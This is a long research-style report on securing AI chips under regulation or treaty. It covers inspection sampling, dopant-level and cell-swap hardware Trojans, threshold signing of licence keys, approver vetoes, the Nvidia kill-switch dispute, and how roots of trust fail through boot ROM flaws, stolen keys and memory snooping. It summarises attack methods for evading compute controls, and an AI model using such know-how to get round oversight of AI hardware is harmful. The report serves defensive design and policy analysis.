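The sample would need 299 chips if 1% are altered and 2,995 if 0.1% are. At $25,000 a chip, the samples alone would cost about $7.5 million or $75 million. Sampling chips before the factory adds the package and the expensive memory would save money but miss any chip swapped later.

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000, which would be 100 chips from this fleet. If 1,000 chips had been altered, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. They also suggest assigning chips to customers at random. If a company had secretly arranged for 1,000 altered chips and bought a tenth of the factory's output, it would then receive only about 100 of them.

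An alteration to the masks appears in every chip, so inspectors need to examine only one. But if somebody has altered one chip out of 100,000, inspectors would have to destroy 95,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling, like seals, is therefore of little use when a single altered chip matters, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough for an attacker to steal a powerful AI model.

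All these figures hold only if inspectors recognise every alteration they photograph. Missing half of the replaced seals at random only doubled the sample needed. But altered chips from the same source probably all contain the same change, so inspectors may recognise it in all of them or in none, and if they can't recognise it, no sample is large enough.

### Changes that a microscope can miss

Dopants are impurities that determine how each region of a transistor conducts electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) presents Trojans that change only the dopants. In one example, a gate that should flip its input bit always outputs 1. The wires and the visible outlines of the transistors stay the same, and those are usually all that inspectors can photograph reliably.

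The researchers applied this to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. They fixed most of its internal bits, so that its output depended on only 32 unpredictable bits. The output still passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness, and the altered circuit could still give the expected checksum in its built-in self-test. Someone who knew the fixed bits could try every possibility in 72 minutes at a million per second. If the fleet's chips generated their device keys this way, that person could work out the keys without physical access to the chips.

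In a second design, Becker and colleagues changed the power consumption of two gates in an encryption circuit so that the chip's power use revealed the secret key. Every output stayed correct, so testing the outputs could not expose the change. Inspecting the masks might expose it, because some of them control where the dopants go.

Other Trojans change the visible layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well inspectors could find such changes on four real chips of different generations. One team created ten differences between each chip and its design file by adding or replacing cells, the small ready-made circuits that engineers combine into larger ones. The other team had to find them by comparing microscope images with the file. The differences affected 40 of the four chips' 3.4 million cells.

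| Process size | Differences found | False alarms | Area imaged | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours |

Finding 37 of 40 changes is impressive, but finding all ten on one chip is weaker evidence than it looks, because an inspector who recognises three-quarters of such changes would still find all ten about 6% of the time. The positions were also random, whereas an attacker would choose the changes hardest to see.

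All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. One of the researchers suggested in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find them. In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues found all 40 differences in the same images using a simpler method. They compared the positions of the vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise.

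The same study found a problem that better software can't solve. The 28 nm cell library, the factory's catalogue of ready-made cells, contained five pairs of cells that do opposite jobs but have the same pattern of vias. To show what an attacker could do with them, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in the design of a small open-source processor. The change gave every program the highest level of access, which would let it read secret keys or bypass secure boot. Nobody manufactured this chip, and a simple test of its access controls would have exposed the change. A more careful attacker would add a hidden trigger, which would require replacing more cells.

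The designer can avoid using any cell that has a lookalike, so that a swapped-in cell would look different from the one it replaced. For the 28 nm library, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased the processor's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. These increases are small enough that a buyer could reasonably insist on this for any root of trust.

### Inspection at the size of current AI chips

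Current AI chips use processes with names such as "4 nanometre", several generations smaller than 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as chips shrink, though they had only one 28 nm library to judge from. There seems to be no published experiment like Puschner's at the sizes used in current AI chips. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reconstructing chip designs and could reproduce the key results of only seven. They also found a widening gap between academic research and modern manufacturing. The equipment costs millions of dollars, so most practical work of this kind takes place in national security and supply-chain programmes.

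Some of the necessary techniques do work on smaller circuits. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) stripped whole 10 nm chips layer by layer from the back. Before removing the transistors, they could also see the wells, which are the doped regions of silicon in which the transistors sit. Seeing the wells wouldn't necessarily reveal Becker's Trojans, which leave them unchanged. Dorschel and colleagues note that other microscope methods can show dopants more directly, but expect these methods to be expensive and difficult to use across a whole chip.

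X-ray imaging might one day make it possible to inspect a chip without destroying it. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that researchers have produced three-dimensional images of a modern chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. But they first cut out a piece less than 5 micrometres wide, and they used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Fattaruso reports in *Physics Today* that collecting the data took 40 hours and that an upgrade could in theory reduce this to one. At one hour per piece, covering a square millimetre would still take nearly six years. For ordinary laboratories, *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) concludes that the industry has no great option for quick, non-destructive imaging of details smaller than 500 nanometres.

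Inspecting a small root of trust is far more practical than inspecting a whole chip. At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, one microscope would take about three and a half years to photograph an H100's 814 mm² die, and the original method would raise some 300,000 false alarms. A 1 mm² root would take 37 hours and produce fewer than 400 false alarms. An off-switch with gates all over the die loses much of this advantage, because inspectors would also have to check the gates and the wiring around them.

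The designer could also put the root on a separate chip made with an older process, such as 40 nm, which inspectors can examine more reliably. But an attacker can reach the connection between two chips more easily than a wire inside one. A separate root is probably better for a reporting mechanism in an inspected enclosure, while an off-switch for stolen chips needs to be part of the AI chip.

### Testing finished and deployed chips

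Electrical tests are cheap enough to use on every chip, and they can confirm that the chip rejects a forged licence, an old nonce or unsigned firmware. But they rarely find a Trojan that waits for a trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion random numbers a second would need hundreds of years to find it.

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes screening large numbers of chips by their power use, since a Trojan may draw power even when the outputs are correct. Testers need a chip they know to be good for comparison, but the inspection that would prove a chip good also destroys it. They can therefore record the power use of a sample of chips before cutting them up for imaging. If the images match the design, the recordings can serve as the standard for the rest of the fleet.

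Very small Trojans would still escape detection. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that such comparisons typically can't detect a Trojan more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the original design. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so even at the 10,000 limit, a Trojan of fewer than 8 million transistors would typically be missed. Testing the root while the rest of the chip is idle should help, but probably not enough to reveal two altered gates.

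Chips also need checking after delivery. Aarne and Petrie want tamper-evident packaging for every shipment between facilities. On arrival, the regulator can challenge each chip and compare its certificate with the factory's list. This confirms that the right device key has arrived, but it doesn't rule out a component added beside it. An X-ray might show an extra die inside the package, although *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) explains that fine wiring and dense solder bumps make advanced packages hard to inspect.

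Some deployed chips should go to people who will try to break them. Aarne and Petrie propose giving security researchers randomly chosen devices and rewarding teams, including intelligence agencies, that compromise a chip or the production process. Testers should also trigger the tamper response on some sampled chips to confirm that it disables them. If nobody breaks the chips, the strength of that evidence depends on the attackers' skill, budget and time, so the regulator should publish those along with the result.

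### Open, closed and programmable designs

With an open design, such as Caliptra or OpenTitan, a buyer can choose its own reviewers and repeat the proofs. Two rival states can examine the same files without relying on each other's experts. But publishing the files doesn't guarantee that anyone competent reads them. Aarne and Petrie note that open projects usually have limited resources, though they think governments and philanthropists could easily fix that shortage.

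When a chip's design is closed, a laboratory examines the chip under a confidentiality agreement and certifies it, for example under FIPS 140-3. This can be enough for a buyer who trusts the laboratory and the manufacturer, but a treaty partner would have to trust a laboratory that a rival government might influence. Aarne and Petrie add that commercial manufacturers hurry to release products and tend to plan for weaker attackers than a treaty requires. A manufacturer that won't publish its design could let the other side's experts study it in a secure room, but those experts would also need a way to confirm that the factory used the version they saw.

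Programmable logic makes it harder for the factory to target particular circuits. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of many similar circuits that the customer connects into a design after manufacture, so the factory doesn't know which circuits will hold the key or check the licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest varying the arrangement from chip to chip, which makes many Trojans impractical, and point out that the regular structure may be easier to inspect. But the FPGA still needs fixed circuits to load and protect the customer's design, because a company that could load a different design could remove the licence check.

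### Processors that vote and keys in pieces

A treaty could also avoid relying on any single manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same checks on three guarantee processors from different makers and acting on the majority result. The table assumes that each processor has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, independently of the others. It compares the chance that backdoors could allow forbidden work with the chance that they could block lawful work.

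| Arrangement | Could allow forbidden work | Could block lawful work |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 5% | 5% |
| Two, and both must approve | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three, and two must approve | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three, and all must approve | 0.01% | 14% |

Majority voting improves both figures. But if two blocs each supply a processor, each has to assume that the other controls the processor it supplied. Requiring both processors to approve prevents either bloc from cheating alone, but it also gives each the power to stop the other's chips. A third processor would remove that power, if the blocs could find a maker they both considered neutral.

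The circuit that counts the votes also becomes part of the root of trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting this circuit with nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They also consider letting each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to breach. They wouldn't have each bloc build the other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in their licensing could let one bloc shut down the other's chips.

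Voting doesn't protect a secret that every processor holds, because one bad processor can leak it. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, solved this by splitting the key. In a small example, three chips hold the numbers 14, 30 and 62, and the key is the remainder when their sum is divided by 101, which is 5. Someone who knows only 14 and 30 has learned nothing, because the third number could still make the key anything from 0 to 100. In the real system, the chips sign together without ever assembling the key. If each of k chips has a chance p of being compromised, the chance that at least one is honest, and so the key is safe, is

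1 − pᵏ.

A signing key can be split across several chips so that it stays safe as long as one of them is sound. If each of three chips has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is sound is 99.9%. A research device built from 120 security chips added less than 1% overhead to signing, though its builders still had to trust the software and the person who chose the suppliers. The calculation doesn't apply if all the chips come from one factory and share a hidden flaw, because they would fail together. Splitting the key suits a device that signs licences or certificates better than an AI chip, which has less room for several independent processors.

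### The argument over secrecy

Makers of secure hardware often hide how their products detect tampering because they can't move the sensors in 100,000 enclosures after an attacker learns where they are. An encryption method, by contrast, can be public because its only secret is a key, which the user can replace. Petrie and Aarne also describe hardware security as favouring the attacker more than cryptography does, so hiding the design may be worthwhile even if it delays an attacker only modestly.

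But the delay mainly adds to the attacker's research cost, and an extra $5 million spread across the whole fleet is only $50 a chip. One leaked document could eliminate that extra cost. The company can also cut up some of its own chips to learn what the manufacturer withheld.

Aarne and Petrie argue that under a treaty, the main attackers are the participating states, which will know how the system works anyway. Secrecy would mostly keep out the independent researchers who might find flaws and report them. Karadağ and colleagues describe a related problem in inspection research, where legal uncertainty and a shortage of shared data make it hard to tell which methods work.

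The case against secrecy is stronger for the logic, boot code and key-handling procedures than for the enclosure, because outside reviewers can find mistakes in them before the factory makes those mistakes permanent. A sensible compromise for the enclosure is to publish the general design but randomly vary details, such as the path of the mesh, from one device to the next. An attacker who learned one layout would then have to start again on the next chip, which would also raise the attacker's cost per chip.

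### Evidence to ask for

A buyer who mainly wants to protect its own data can accept most of the following evidence from an independent laboratory. A regulator should choose the laboratory and the samples itself. Treaty partners should each be able to repeat the design checks and watch the factory, because neither can be expected to take the other's word.

| Evidence | Reason to ask further questions |
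|---|---|
| The root's full design and boot code, with the attacks it should withstand | Reviewers saw only a summary or selected blocks |
| The list of proved properties and their assumptions | The proofs leave out debugging, test circuits or resets |
| Comparisons of the design, layout and masks, including the masks for dopants | Only the manufacturer ran them |
| A list of lookalike cells, and proof that the root uses none | Nobody has checked the cell library |
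| Witnessed totals of chips, rejects and certificates | The totals disagree, or device keys existed outside the chips |
| The sampling plan and the smallest share of altered chips it can detect | The manufacturer chose the samples |
| Results of a blind inspection with planted changes, including misses and false alarms | The test used an older process than the chip does |
| Reports from outside attackers, with their budget, time and cost per chip | The only evidence is a certificate |
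| Records of each chip's journey from the factory, and checks on arrival | Chips spent time unsealed or unaccounted for |
| A schedule for repeating the checks | The factory, masks or boot code have changed since the last review |

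## Deciding who holds the signing keys

A chip that matches its design exactly and survives every attack on its enclosure can still be misused by someone who steals the authority's private key. If the thief signs licences for the 500 smuggled chips, the chips will find the signatures valid and start work. If a minister orders the authority to stop signing, the other 99,500 chips will also work as designed and shut down when their licences run out. The regulator therefore has to decide who holds the private keys as carefully as it checks the hardware.

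### Four powers and their holders

Governing the fleet involves four powers, and a dishonest holder can do different damage with each:

- Whoever certifies device identities can issue a certificate for a key that exists only on a laptop, and so invent a chip.
- Whoever signs firmware can release a version that skips the licence check or copies the owner's data.
- Whoever issues licences can unlock stolen chips or refuse to renew lawful ones.
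- Whoever revokes certificates, firmware or licences can make an honest chip fail its checks, or leave a stolen key valid.

Today Nvidia certifies its own GPUs, signs their firmware and runs the service that lists revoked certificates. Nobody issues operating licences, because the GPUs work without them. A regulator who relies on Nvidia's signatures should ask how many employees must approve each one.

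The table shows one plausible way to divide the powers under three other schemes.

| Power | Nvidia's present system | National scheme | Industry scheme | Multilateral scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify identities | Nvidia | Manufacturer, with government witnesses | Each manufacturer, to a shared standard | Manufacturer, with witnesses from each bloc |
| Sign firmware | Nvidia | Manufacturer and regulator together | Manufacturer | All the participating powers |
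| Issue licences | Nobody | A government agency | Manufacturer or industry body | Any one state, or a set number of them |
| Revoke | Nvidia | A government agency | Industry body | A set number of states |

Dividing the licence key among five governments achieves little if firmware checks the licences and one manufacturer holds the firmware key, because the manufacturer can use that key to unlock the chips without them.

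A national scheme is the simplest to set up, but it leaves foreign customers dependent on one government. If the US Commerce Department signed the licences for chips in a foreign data centre, it could halt the data centre during an unrelated trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie consider letting the government of the country where a chip is meant to work sign its licences instead. That would protect the host country from the US government, but a host government that tolerated smuggling could keep licensing chips after they left the country, and it could abuse its power over individual users. A region lock, which lets chips work only near an authorised landmark server, is harder to abuse because the server's operator can restrict chips only by location and can't single out particular ones.

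An industry scheme could start sooner, since Nvidia already has most of the keys. But manufacturers have commercial reasons to control what their customers do. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. A manufacturer with a licence key could block this use and sell those customers data-centre chips instead.

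*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) would let the people affected by an AI system decide whether to license it. They contribute a special currency for or against the licence, and the scheme adds the square roots of each side's contributions and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each score (5 × 2)² = 100, which beats one rich opponent who gives 36 and scores 36. Someone would still have to hold the key that signs the licence. The scheme excludes systems that could do irreversible harm, and its designers have not solved the problem of an AI manipulating the voters.

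### Requiring several holders to sign

Whichever body holds the signing keys, no employee should be able to sign alone. In threshold signing, several people or organisations each hold a share of the private key, and a set number of them must cooperate to produce a signature.

A small RSA key with the public numbers 33 and 3 and the secret number 7 turns the hash 4 into the signature 16. Three officials could split the secret by holding the numbers 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. Each raises the hash to the power of their own number and takes the remainder on division by 33, which gives 4, 16 and 25. Multiplying these gives 1,600, and dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, the correct signature. The officials can therefore sign without anyone assembling the 7 and having a chance to copy it.

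This version needs all three officials. To let any three of five sign, the shares can be points on a curve. Suppose the secret is 5 and the curve is

y = 5 + 3x + 2x².

A secret key can be split among five holders so that any three can recover it. If the secret is 5, for example, it can be the constant term of the curve y = 2x² + 3x + 5. The holders receive the curve's values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 19, 32, 49 and 70. Any three points determine the curve, and its value at x = 0 is the secret. The first three holders can calculate it as 3 × 10 − 3 × 19 + 32 = 5. Two holders can't work it out, because for every possible secret there is a curve of this form through their two points. Real threshold signature schemes build on this method so that any three holders can produce a signature without assembling the key.

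If the holders each have a share of one private key, the chip needs only one public key and checks one ordinary signature. The holders can also pass new shares to their successors without changing the chip, which matters if the public key is hardwired. Alternatively, the chip could store five public keys and require three separate signatures. That takes more circuitry, but it shows who signed, which treaty partners might want to know.

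If each of the five keys has an independent 5% chance of theft in a year, the chance that thieves get three or more is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%.

That is about one-fortieth of the risk with a single key. But a thief can collect shares over several years. Each share has a 22.6% chance of being stolen within five years, and the chance that at least three are stolen rises to 8%. The holders can reduce this risk by replacing their shares every year with new ones for the same private key. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so the thief has to steal three in the same year, and the five-year risk falls to about 0.6%.

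The weak assumption is that each holder's share is exposed independently of the others. The five holders might use the same model of security module, hire the same contractor or live under a government that can compel all of them. If one event a century exposes every share, the yearly risk rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and adding more holders hardly reduces it. Five departments of one government would be little safer than a single holder. The shares should therefore go to organisations in different countries that use different equipment.

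An attacker might also trick the holders into signing malicious firmware. If the holders all use the same software to review firmware, someone who controls that software can show them a harmless version while they sign a different one. Each holder should calculate the firmware's hash on separate equipment before signing.

People can review firmware carefully a few times a year, but with thousands of locks on each chip, the fleet might need 11,600 licences a second, too many for people to review. The holders would have to leave their key shares on servers that sign automatically for approved chips, and thieves can attack those servers through the network. To limit the damage from a stolen licence key, the holders could keep a main key offline and use it once a month to approve a new licence key. The chips would then need a clock or counter to reject the old monthly keys.

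### Lost keys and holders who refuse

Stronger protection against key theft makes it easier to block lawful users, by accident or on purpose. The table assumes that each key has a 5% yearly chance of theft and, separately, a 5% chance that its holder loses it or refuses to sign.

| Signatures required | Thieves can sign | The authority can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
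| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

If the authority permanently lost the ability to sign, the company's $2.5 billion fleet would become useless once its licences ran out. Petrie treats destroying the keys as an attack in its own right. He recommends encrypted backups in several distant places, strict physical access controls, and hardware security modules, which use a key without releasing it.

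Backups reduce the risk of losing the key but increase the risk of theft. If each holder keeps a second copy of their share with the same 5% risk of theft, the chance that thieves get three different shares rises from 0.12% to 0.8%. If each copy also has an independent 5% chance of loss, the chance that three holders lose both copies falls to about one in six million. Backups are probably worthwhile, especially if each holder keeps the password for the encrypted copy somewhere else.

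If the fleet is split into ten batches of 10,000 chips, each with its own key, a stolen or lost key affects only a tenth of the fleet. But with ten keys to steal, the chance that thieves can sign for at least one batch is about 1.2% a year. Separate keys also offer little protection if each holder keeps their shares of all ten keys in the same safe.

Longer licences, renewed early, would carry the fleet through a short interruption in signing, though stolen chips would also run for longer.

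These measures help with accidents, but they can't make an unwilling holder sign.

### Updates that rival states control

Aarne and Petrie propose that a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, should all have to sign any change to the firmware or rules of a flexHEG device. The factory would load the approvers' public keys during assembly. Each update would expire after a set time, perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using old rules indefinitely. In a treaty, an approver could refuse to sign as a negotiating tactic.

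Unanimity stops a majority from writing rules that cripple one state's chips, but it also lets the approver most tolerant of risk decide how strict the rules are. Any approver could refuse to approve the next update, and let the current one expire, unless the others made concessions. A state that had secretly unlocked its own chips would have a strong motive to do this, because its refusal would disable only its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie note, however, that states falling behind in AI might want such a veto to persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

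To reduce the scope for blackmail, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. But then all the approvers might sign stricter rules while some of them secretly extended the old ones for their own data centres. Attestation would expose chips that still ran the old rules, but a state could claim to have lost those chips in transit. Another possible remedy, though nobody has yet worked out the details, is to keep each approver's key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs and won't approve two sets of rules for the same period.

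The states could vote instead, but the largest would probably insist on enough votes to block a change. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it. Aarne and Petrie's formula gives 33, leaving the others with the 67 they need to pass it.

For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a signature from any one of several major states. Switching off a company's chips would then require all of those states to refuse to sign. This protects lawful owners well, but a single stolen key could unlock every chip. Each state could also license its own chips, including any it claimed to have lost. The arrangement therefore suits a scheme against smugglers and terrorists better than one meant to let states restrain each other.

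A device could also fall back on permanent baseline rules when an update expires. These might allow any computation on a small enough cluster, so that no authority could take away all use of the chips. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, but think it would be very hard to build into early versions. Smugglers could use the baseline too, so it would have to be strict enough to prevent training a large model.

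### The backdoor dispute

Owners' fears about such powers have a precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while preserving the government's ability to listen. Two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key, so neither could decrypt a call alone. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could evade the government's access by forging a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. The government abandoned the plan within a few years. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites Clipper as proof that built-in access creates centralized weaknesses and destroys users' confidence.

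Clipper is a useful warning about key custody, because dividing a key between two agencies of the same government did little to reassure people who distrusted that government. The comparison is only partly fair, since someone with both halves of a Clipper key could decrypt private calls, while someone with a licence key can start or stop chips but can't decrypt anything.

On 31 July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking and statements by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature. Neither is evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but the summons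 suggests that merely proposing such controls can reduce foreign trust in a manufacturer.

Nvidia published its statement the following week in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports. David Reber Jr., its chief security officer, said that its GPUs do not have kill switches or backdoors and never should. He called such controls single points of failure and a gift to hackers, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He accepted software tools that customers know about and agree to use.

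His warning about single points of failure is right for an off-switch with one key, but less so for an off-switch whose control is split among well-separated holders. Nvidia's firmware-signing key is a similar risk unless the company has divided control of it. His objection about consent is stronger, because an owner can decline a firmware update and keep using the GPU, but an owner whose licence is about to expire has no such choice.

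The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law then objected to the Chip Security Act, arguing that its tracking mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities and that the bill would require the government to study further mechanisms, including a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, replied that it didn't want kill switches or backdoors either. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Senator Elizabeth Warren, another supporter, describes the aim as tagging exported chips to show which country they go to.

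Nvidia has moved closer to the Act's supporters on tracking. Its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies weakens its earlier argument based on consent. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* also calls Nvidia's new openness to export limits a notable shift. These changes don't commit Nvidia to a kill switch, so that dispute will probably return when Bill Foster introduces his licensing bill in 2027.

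### Limiting use without reading data

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality (nobody else can read the owner's data), integrity (nobody else can alter it) and availability (nobody else can stop the owner from using it). Davidad (David Dalrymple) argues in the recorded talk *flexHEG* that an authority can limit availability without gaining any power over confidentiality or integrity. The owner would have to be able to trust that no later firmware update could give the authority that power, and the authority could restrict the chips only under published policies.

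For a simple licence, the claim is plausible. The gate must be able to block the owner's data, but it doesn't have to understand the data or send it anywhere. Reviewers could try to prove from the design that the gate either passes data unchanged or blocks it, and that it always opens for a valid licence. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the factory built that design.

The owner would also want to know that no data leaves the building. Davidad wants the mechanism to work through a data diode, a link that physically carries signals in only one direction. The owner can check that the link is one-way without trusting the chip, by installing one with a transmitter outside and only a receiver inside. A chip behind this link can't send out a random nonce. Numbered licences could still work, because the authority can sign the next number without hearing from the chip. Issuing fixed licences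 at fixed intervals would also keep the authority from learning how heavily each chip is used.

Firmware updates are harder because a later version could add a way to copy data. The owner's experts need time to examine each one, but Davidad wants the authority to be able to change policies as often as every ten minutes in an emergency. A reasonable compromise would let the authority use urgent messages only to switch between policies that the owner had already examined, while new code waited for a review period of, say, 14 days.

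Rules about particular kinds of computation weaken the claim further. To block training on dangerous biological data, for example, something inside the enclosure has to examine the training data. The owner must then verify that the result reaches only the gate. If the authority also learns that the chip blocked a job, it learns something about what the owner was doing.

An authority can halt a fleet without a secret command by letting the chips' licences expire. Nobody can tell by inspecting a chip whether the authority will keep signing. An owner could reasonably ask for a public record of every refusal, advance notice, an appeal to an independent body, and compensation for chips that stop without good cause.

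## When the root is compromised

A chip can pass every check before it is sold and fail years later, when somebody finds a flaw, steals a key or bribes an employee. The severity depends on what the attacker gains. Some failures are obvious within minutes, but others are hard to notice because every chip in a fleet of 100,000 keeps reporting normally.

| What the attacker has | What the verifier sees | Who gains | Chips affected | Possible repair |
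|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device key | A valid reply for a chip that may be elsewhere | An owner hiding that chip | One, if verifiers look for duplicates | Revoke one certificate |
| A flaw in unalterable code | Valid replies from every chip | Anyone who learns the flaw | All 100,000 | None, except in chips not yet made |
| The firmware signing key | An unfamiliar hash, if the root still measures correctly | Owners who want to remove a restriction | Every chip that trusts the key | Change the key, if the chips allow it |
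| The licence signing key | Nothing, if the unlocked chips are offline | Holders of stolen chips | Every chip that trusts the key | Change the key, but not on stolen chips |
| The main processor's attestation key | Valid reports about software that isn't running | An owner hiding forbidden work | From the eight GPUs in one server to the whole fleet | Revoke the key, and sometimes update firmware |
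| A way round the gate | Nothing unusual | Owners without a licence | Every chip of that design | Update the gate, if it is firmware |

### A copied device key

If the company copies the device key out of chip 41,207 and ships the chip abroad, a laptop in the approved building can use the key to reply to the regulator in the chip's place. If the regulator expects exactly one reply from each listed chip, that key hides only one missing chip. Hiding 1,000 chips this way would cost the company $12 million at the sample prices.

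This limit holds only if verifiers look for duplicates, including in each other's records. Suppose the company sells the chip to a data centre in a second country, where another regulator runs its own checks. The laptop responds to the first regulator's checks while the chip responds to the second's. If the regulators compare lists, they will find one identity in two places. Otherwise both will count the chip as present.

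### Flaws in code that nobody can change

A break in the boot ROM that works on every chip of a model is far worse. In April 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin published a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch console. Anyone holding a Switch could exploit the flaw to run unapproved software, with very little equipment. Nintendo could fix the consoles it had yet to make, but not the nearly 18 million it had already sold. The Tegra could load small corrections to its boot ROM from fuses, but the factory had blocked further writing to those fuses before sale.

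Microsoft's Xbox One lasted longer than the Nintendo Switch. In 2026, more than 12 years after the console went on sale, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated what TechSpot calls the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware defences. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* reports that the flaw is in the silicon, so Microsoft can't patch it. But the attack took deep expertise to develop and needs physical work on each console, and KitGuru reports that it affects only the original 2013 model. Both consoles suffered a class-wide break, but each additional Xbox still takes equipment and skill to unlock, whereas unlocking another Switch cost almost nothing.

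AMD's server processors had a defence against this kind of failure. Each processor has a secret root seed, S, and each firmware version v receives a signing secret made from it:

K(v) = H applied 255 − v times to S.

Version 3's secret is S hashed 252 times, and version 4's is S hashed 251 times. Someone who steals version 4's secret can hash it once more to get version 3's, but can't work backwards from version 3's to version 4's. If a bug in version 3 leaks its secret, the owner installs version 4 and the verifier stops accepting version 3, which makes the stolen secret useless.

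The scheme fails if an attacker obtains the seed S. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. They combined a known flaw in the boot ROM with write access to fuses that AMD had protected only against reading. With the seed, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, including future ones. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. Disclosure does little to help a verifier, though, because nobody can change the code that contains the flaw.

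Locking the fuses is the better choice in a regulated fleet, even though it prevented a repair in Nvidia's case, because the owner is the likely attacker and has years to experiment. AMD's fuses were unlocked, which helped the attackers.

A flaw in the replaceable part of a root is much easier to handle. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned of a critical flaw in a component called SROOT in Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer. The flaw let privileged users reach protected areas of the chip, and Nvidia released an update to fix it. An honest owner would install the update, but a regulator would have to refuse reports from machines still running the old version.

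### Stolen signing keys

In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and leaked data including two certificates for signing Windows software and their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted new drivers signed with them because of an exception for old drivers. Within days, criminals were using the certificates to make malware look like Nvidia's software. The keys could not sign GPU firmware, so the GPUs' own roots of trust were unaffected. But the case shows that an expiry date doesn't revoke a stolen key unless the verifier enforces that date.

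If thieves stole the fleet's firmware key, a chip with a sound boot ROM that reports its firmware's hash would still expose their firmware, because the hash would be unfamiliar. But the thieves could bypass an off-switch whose licence check runs in firmware, because their firmware could leave out the check.

The theft of a licence key is harder to detect. If the 500 smuggled chips are offline, the authority may never learn that somebody is licensing them.

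Someone who steals the manufacturer's certificate-signing key can't add a chip to the regulator's list, but could issue a second certificate that names chip 41,207 and contains the thief's own key. The thief could do the same for all 100,000 chips without opening any of them. The regulator can prevent this by recording a hash of each chip's public key at delivery and rejecting any other key for that chip. At 32 bytes per hash, the full record takes 3.2 megabytes.

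Some leaked keys can't be used to sign code. Wccftech reports a leak of keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM, which Sony could change only in new hardware, and describes more than 60 million consoles as effectively unlocked for life. It also says the keys are useless to ordinary owners and mainly help experts decrypt and study the start-up code. That makes other flaws easier to find, but it is less harmful than leaking a key that can approve new code.

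### Attacks through the main processor

To check which training software the company runs, a regulator also needs a report from the server's main processor. These reports became much easier to forge in 2025.

The weakness is in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data stored at the same address always gives the same encrypted value, so an eavesdropper who sees a value repeated there knows that the data was the same both times. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that records traffic between a processor and its memory, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used the device to extract the key behind Intel's attestations from a machine whose attestation status was fully trusted and up to date.

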